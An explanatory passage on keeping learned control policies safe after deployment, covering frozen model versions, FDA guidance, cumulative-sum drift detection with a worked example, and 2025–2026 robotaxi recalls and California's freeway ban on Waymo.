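Developers therefore usually freeze a policy, collect new data while people use it, retrain a separate copy, test that copy and release it as a new version. Freezing also helps investigators, who can rerun an incident with the same network that made the decision. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that all AI devices then on the American market were "locked", meaning their algorithms couldn't change on their own.

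The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates, but suggests that makers set boundaries on them. It also asks whether a maker has criteria for going back to an earlier version. A hospital could restore last month's policy in minutes, but it would have to check patients partway through treatment, since the new policy might have put them in states that the old one had never encountered.

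### Detecting drift

A frozen policy can still become less safe because patients, equipment and roads change. Developers call this gradual form of distribution shift drift. The FDA's 2024 guidance mentions drift as a possible trigger for retraining. Developers can look for it in three places:

- Inputs. The share of patients with high lactate may rise, or a new laboratory machine may give slightly different results.
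- Decisions. The policy may recommend high doses more often, clinicians may reject more of its advice, or a shield may block more actions.
- Outcomes. Deaths, crashes or near misses may become more common.

Changes in inputs usually appear first but may be harmless. Outcomes matter most, but they take longer to collect and can change for reasons other than the policy. For example, if the death rate rises from 20% to 22%, the policy may have become worse or the hospital may have started admitting sicker patients.

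A cumulative sum chart can detect a small but persistent change. Each week, it adds the amount by which a count exceeds an allowance, and never falls below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Suppose a fleet normally brakes hard 80 times per 10,000 miles, and engineers set the allowance k at 85 and the alarm at 40. Over five weeks, the rates are 88, 92, 95, 97 and 94. The running sum of the amounts above 85 rises to 3, 10, 20, 32 and then 41, which triggers the alarm. No single week would have looked alarming, since chance alone would often produce a rate as high as 97. Engineers still have to examine the drives to find out whether the roads, the brakes or the policy changed.

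Charts of a fleet's overall rates are a poor way to find rare faults. If a few cars passed stopped school buses, the fleet's rate of hard braking would barely change, and it would fall slightly if those cars should have braked hard. Developers need to count each type of serious rule violation separately and give police, schools and passengers a way to report problems the car failed to detect.

### School buses, floodwater and smoke

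Several robotaxi faults led to recalls. A recall of driving software usually means updating it, without having to collect the cars. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles after several had passed school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The Austin school district had counted further violations after an earlier update, so at least one attempted fix was incomplete. Public accounts establish that the software broke a traffic rule, but not that the learned policy was responsible.

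In May 2026, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. It also recalled more than 3,000 vehicles over what the Los Angeles Times describes as a software issue. It isn't clear from the news reports whether the cars failed to detect the water, misjudged its depth, or recognised the danger and continued anyway. Only the last of these would clearly be a bad driving decision.

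In July 2026, Zoox recalled over a hundred vehicles that could fail to identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency scene, Engadget reports. This suggests a fault in perception more than in the driving policy. But the policy may also have been weak, since one that slowed down whenever its sensors gave unclear readings might have reduced the danger.

Engineers could narrow down the cause in each case by rerunning the recorded scene with corrected detections, for example with the bus's stop arm marked as extended. If the car still passed the bus, they would examine the policy and the safety check.

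### California takes Waymo off its freeways

Waymo's cars continued to have trouble with construction zones after several attempted fixes. In April and May 2026, they failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California. One passenger told CBS News that his robotaxi sped up as it drove through a construction zone with police behind it. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. Its recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

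Waymo returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

The California DMV imposed the freeway ban on November 11 by adding a restriction to Waymo's permit, and announced it on November 17. The DMV said the incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and corrective work after similar incidents in May. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that Koopman welcomed the action, calling it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before".

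The DMV's statement describes a dangerous pattern of behaviour but doesn't identify the component that caused it. The two November incidents may have had different causes. A car has to recognise cones and signs to avoid a closed lane, but passing a patrol car during a traffic break could also result from misinterpreting what the officers were trying to do. Better cone detection would not necessarily fix the second problem.

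The restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows that its corrections work. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo told Kelety that it was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

Even a corrected system would take time to verify on the road. By the 3/n rule, showing that a car wrongly enters fewer than one in 1,000 closed construction zones would require about 3,000 closures in a row without an error. If the test cars met 20 suitable closures a day, this would take 150 days. A software change that affected how they handled closures could restart the count. Simulation and staged closures on a test track could provide many more examples, but they would need to include the unusual layouts that originally caused trouble.
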